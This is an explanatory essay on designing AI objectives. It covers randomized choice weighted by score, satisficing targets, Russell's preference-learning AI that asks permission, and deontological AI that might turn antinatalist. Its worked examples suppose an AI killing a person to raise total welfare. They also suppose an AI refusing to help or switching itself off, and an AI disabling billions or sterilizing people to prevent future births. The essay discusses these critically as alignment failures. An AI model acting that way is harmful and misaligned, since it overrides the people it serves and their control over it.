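Heitzig and Potham propose a milder AI that chooses at random, with better actions more likely than worse ones, instead of always choosing the plan with the highest score. In their main version, the probability of an action is proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is its score and β determines how strongly the AI favours high scores. They do this because the AI's model of the world may be wrong and their measure will almost certainly miss something important about power. An AI that pushed the measure as high as possible might do great damage to whatever the measure leaves out.

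That is a sensible precaution against errors in the score, but it works less well when the score favours killing someone. Suppose an AI maximizes total welfare, counts the dead as zero, and can kill or spare each of the three adults. Sparing everyone scores 100, and killing only Cal scores 120. If β is 0.05, the 20-point difference makes the AI twice as likely to kill only Cal as to spare everyone.

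| β | Ana survives | Ben survives | Cal survives | All three survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.05 | 94% | 80% | 33% | 25% |
| 0.2 | Over 99.9% | 99.6% | 6% | 6% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering β gives Cal a better chance of surviving, but it also makes the AI more likely to kill Ana for no reason. The results also depend on how the designer lists the options. If the list contained a hundred ways of killing Cal and only one of leaving him alone, each would get its own share of the probability, and Cal would almost certainly die.

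The AI could instead accept any plan whose score meets a set target. If the target is 90, sparing everyone and killing Cal both meet it, and the target gives the AI no reason to prefer sparing everyone.

A target does more to limit population growth. In the machine economy described earlier, total welfare peaks at 1,250, with 250 people. Any population from 139 to 361 meets a target of 1,000, so an AI that started with 150 people would have no reason to add more. But adding another 200 would also meet the target, so the designer would need a separate rule in favour of leaving things as they are.

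### An AI that has to find out what people want

Russell proposes a different kind of objective and sums it up in three principles: the AI's goal is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its evidence about them. Eckersley's AI was uncertain how to rank populations, whereas this one is uncertain what people want and can learn by watching and asking them. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, Russell said this uncertainty makes it rational for a machine to ask permission and let people switch it off.

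Suppose the AI estimates a 70% chance that people want Cal's life to end, which would make his death worth 20 points, and a 30% chance that they don't, which would make it a loss of 30. Killing him without asking has an expected value of 14 − 9 = 5. Asking first is worth 14, because the AI then kills him only if the answer is yes. It will therefore ask unless doing so lowers the score by more than 9 points. This is an improvement on an AI that is sure of its objective, but the benefit shrinks as the AI becomes more confident. At 99%, asking is worth only 0.3 points more than acting at once, and a short delay could lose more than that.

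In *Human Compatible*, Russell treats a preference as a choice between whole future lives, as if people could watch a film of each before deciding. Cal could in principle compare a film in which he dies tomorrow with one in which he lives for another ten years, and the AI can ask him which he prefers. It cannot ask Dee to compare being born with never being born, because there is no Dee to watch the film in which she is never born. The AI could learn whether Ana and Ben want a child, but their wishes are only indirect evidence of how Dee's life would go.

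The AI therefore still needs a rule about whose preferences count. If only living people count, it has the same reason to neglect later generations as an AI with a fixed list, except where living people care about those generations. If possible people count too, it has to guess what they would want, and it can influence the answer by choosing which of them to create. Russell concedes in the interview that acting for many people raises complications that social scientists have studied for centuries, while acting for one person is relatively straightforward. The AI could try to learn how people want to settle such disputes, for example by a vote, but only living people could vote.

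Even Cal's own choices could mislead the AI. Russell describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds at 15°C. The longer trial involved more discomfort, but most people chose to repeat it, apparently because it ended less badly. Suppose the AI could add five years at −1 after Cal's ten years at −2. His total would fall from −20 to −25, but he might prefer the longer life if memories of whole lives work the same way. The AI would have to decide whether to trust that preference or the sum of his experiences.

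People also have preferences about whether others live. Russell repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. An AI that counted the farmer's satisfaction would treat the neighbour's loss as partly good. Russell considers giving little or no weight to envy and pride, but points out that they are hard to separate from caring and may matter for people's self-esteem.

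### Moral duties instead of a score

All these proposals give the AI some score to raise. A designer could instead build the AI around moral duties, as in deontology, which holds that some acts can be wrong even if they have better consequences. Many deontological theories contain strong rules against harming people. D'Alessandro argues that these rules could lead an AI to oppose all births, even though they make deontology look safer than welfare maximization.

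The argument starts from the common view that reasons against harming people are much stronger than reasons for benefiting them, which is why we may not kill one person to save another. Having a child helps cause all the pain and pleasure in that child's life. Suppose Dee's ten years would contain 50 points of pleasure and 20 of pain, and harms count three times as much as benefits. The weighted harm of the birth would be 60 points, against 50 of benefit, so the birth would be wrong. The argument can apply to most lives even if most are good, as long as their pleasures don't outweigh their pains by a wide enough margin.

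Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill present what they call the paralysis argument. Everyday actions affect who is conceived, so anyone who acts helps to cause the harms in later people's lives, while someone who does nothing only allows harm. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, we should do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill do not defend this conclusion, but use it to press deontologists to change their views.

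An AI that accepted either argument might refuse to help create people, or switch itself off. D'Alessandro expects developers would replace such an AI, perhaps with one that could not switch itself off. Many deontologists think that duties concern an agent's own conduct, so the AI should not kill people to stop them from having children. But it might still try to prevent wrongs that it would otherwise commit itself. If it expected people to use it to settle other galaxies or mass-produce digital minds, it might judge killing or disabling 10 billion people now to be a lesser wrong than helping to create 10^23 later. Several philosophers hold that we should violate a few rights now if that is the only way to avoid violating many more ourselves.

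An AI that refused to do anything wrong in pursuing its goal might still consider painless sterilization permissible, or try to persuade people to stop having children. D'Alessandro also imagines it offering to help develop life-extending technology if humans stop trying to create more people.

Other versions of deontology have problems too. Some forbid imposing serious harm on people without their consent, and no child can consent to being born. Others refuse to add up harms to different people, so a million deaths are no worse than one. One proposal for such theories is a lottery weighted by the number of people each option would save. If the AI had to choose between human extinction and the deaths of half of humanity, this lottery would give extinction a one-in-three chance.

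*Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* argues that deontologists must accept the paralysis argument only if they also accept antinatalism. Most of them reject antinatalism, so they can reject both. D'Alessandro favours a reply by the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, on which causing harm is no worse than allowing it if the act, judged beforehand, does not raise anyone's risk of harm. A designer could write this into the AI's rules, but would then have to decide whether creating Dee raises Dee's risk of harm.

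A reviewer of D'Alessandro's paper asked why an AI would feel responsible for what its later versions do. D'Alessandro answers that if brain surgery were going to turn you into a murderer, you would probably feel responsible for preventing the murders. This analogy seems plausible for a slightly modified version of the same system, but less so for a new system that takes over its job.

The designer could also reduce the extra weight on harms. If harms counted double, Dee's birth would do 40 points of harm and 50 of good, and the AI would allow it. But D'Alessandro points out that the closer harms and benefits come to equal weight, the more the theory resembles consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Giving the AI an overriding duty not to discourage births would be more direct, but that duty could conflict with its duty not to cause harm, and it is unclear what the AI should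 do then.

If their moral theory recommended human extinction, most people would conclude that something was wrong with the theory. D'Alessandro doubts that we can rely on an AI to do the same. This worry is strongest for an AI that follows one theory literally, and an AI that learned from many people's moral judgments might well share their reluctance to accept extinction. D'Alessandro also thinks deontological rules could still be useful in more limited systems, such as chatbots that should not deceive or manipulate people.
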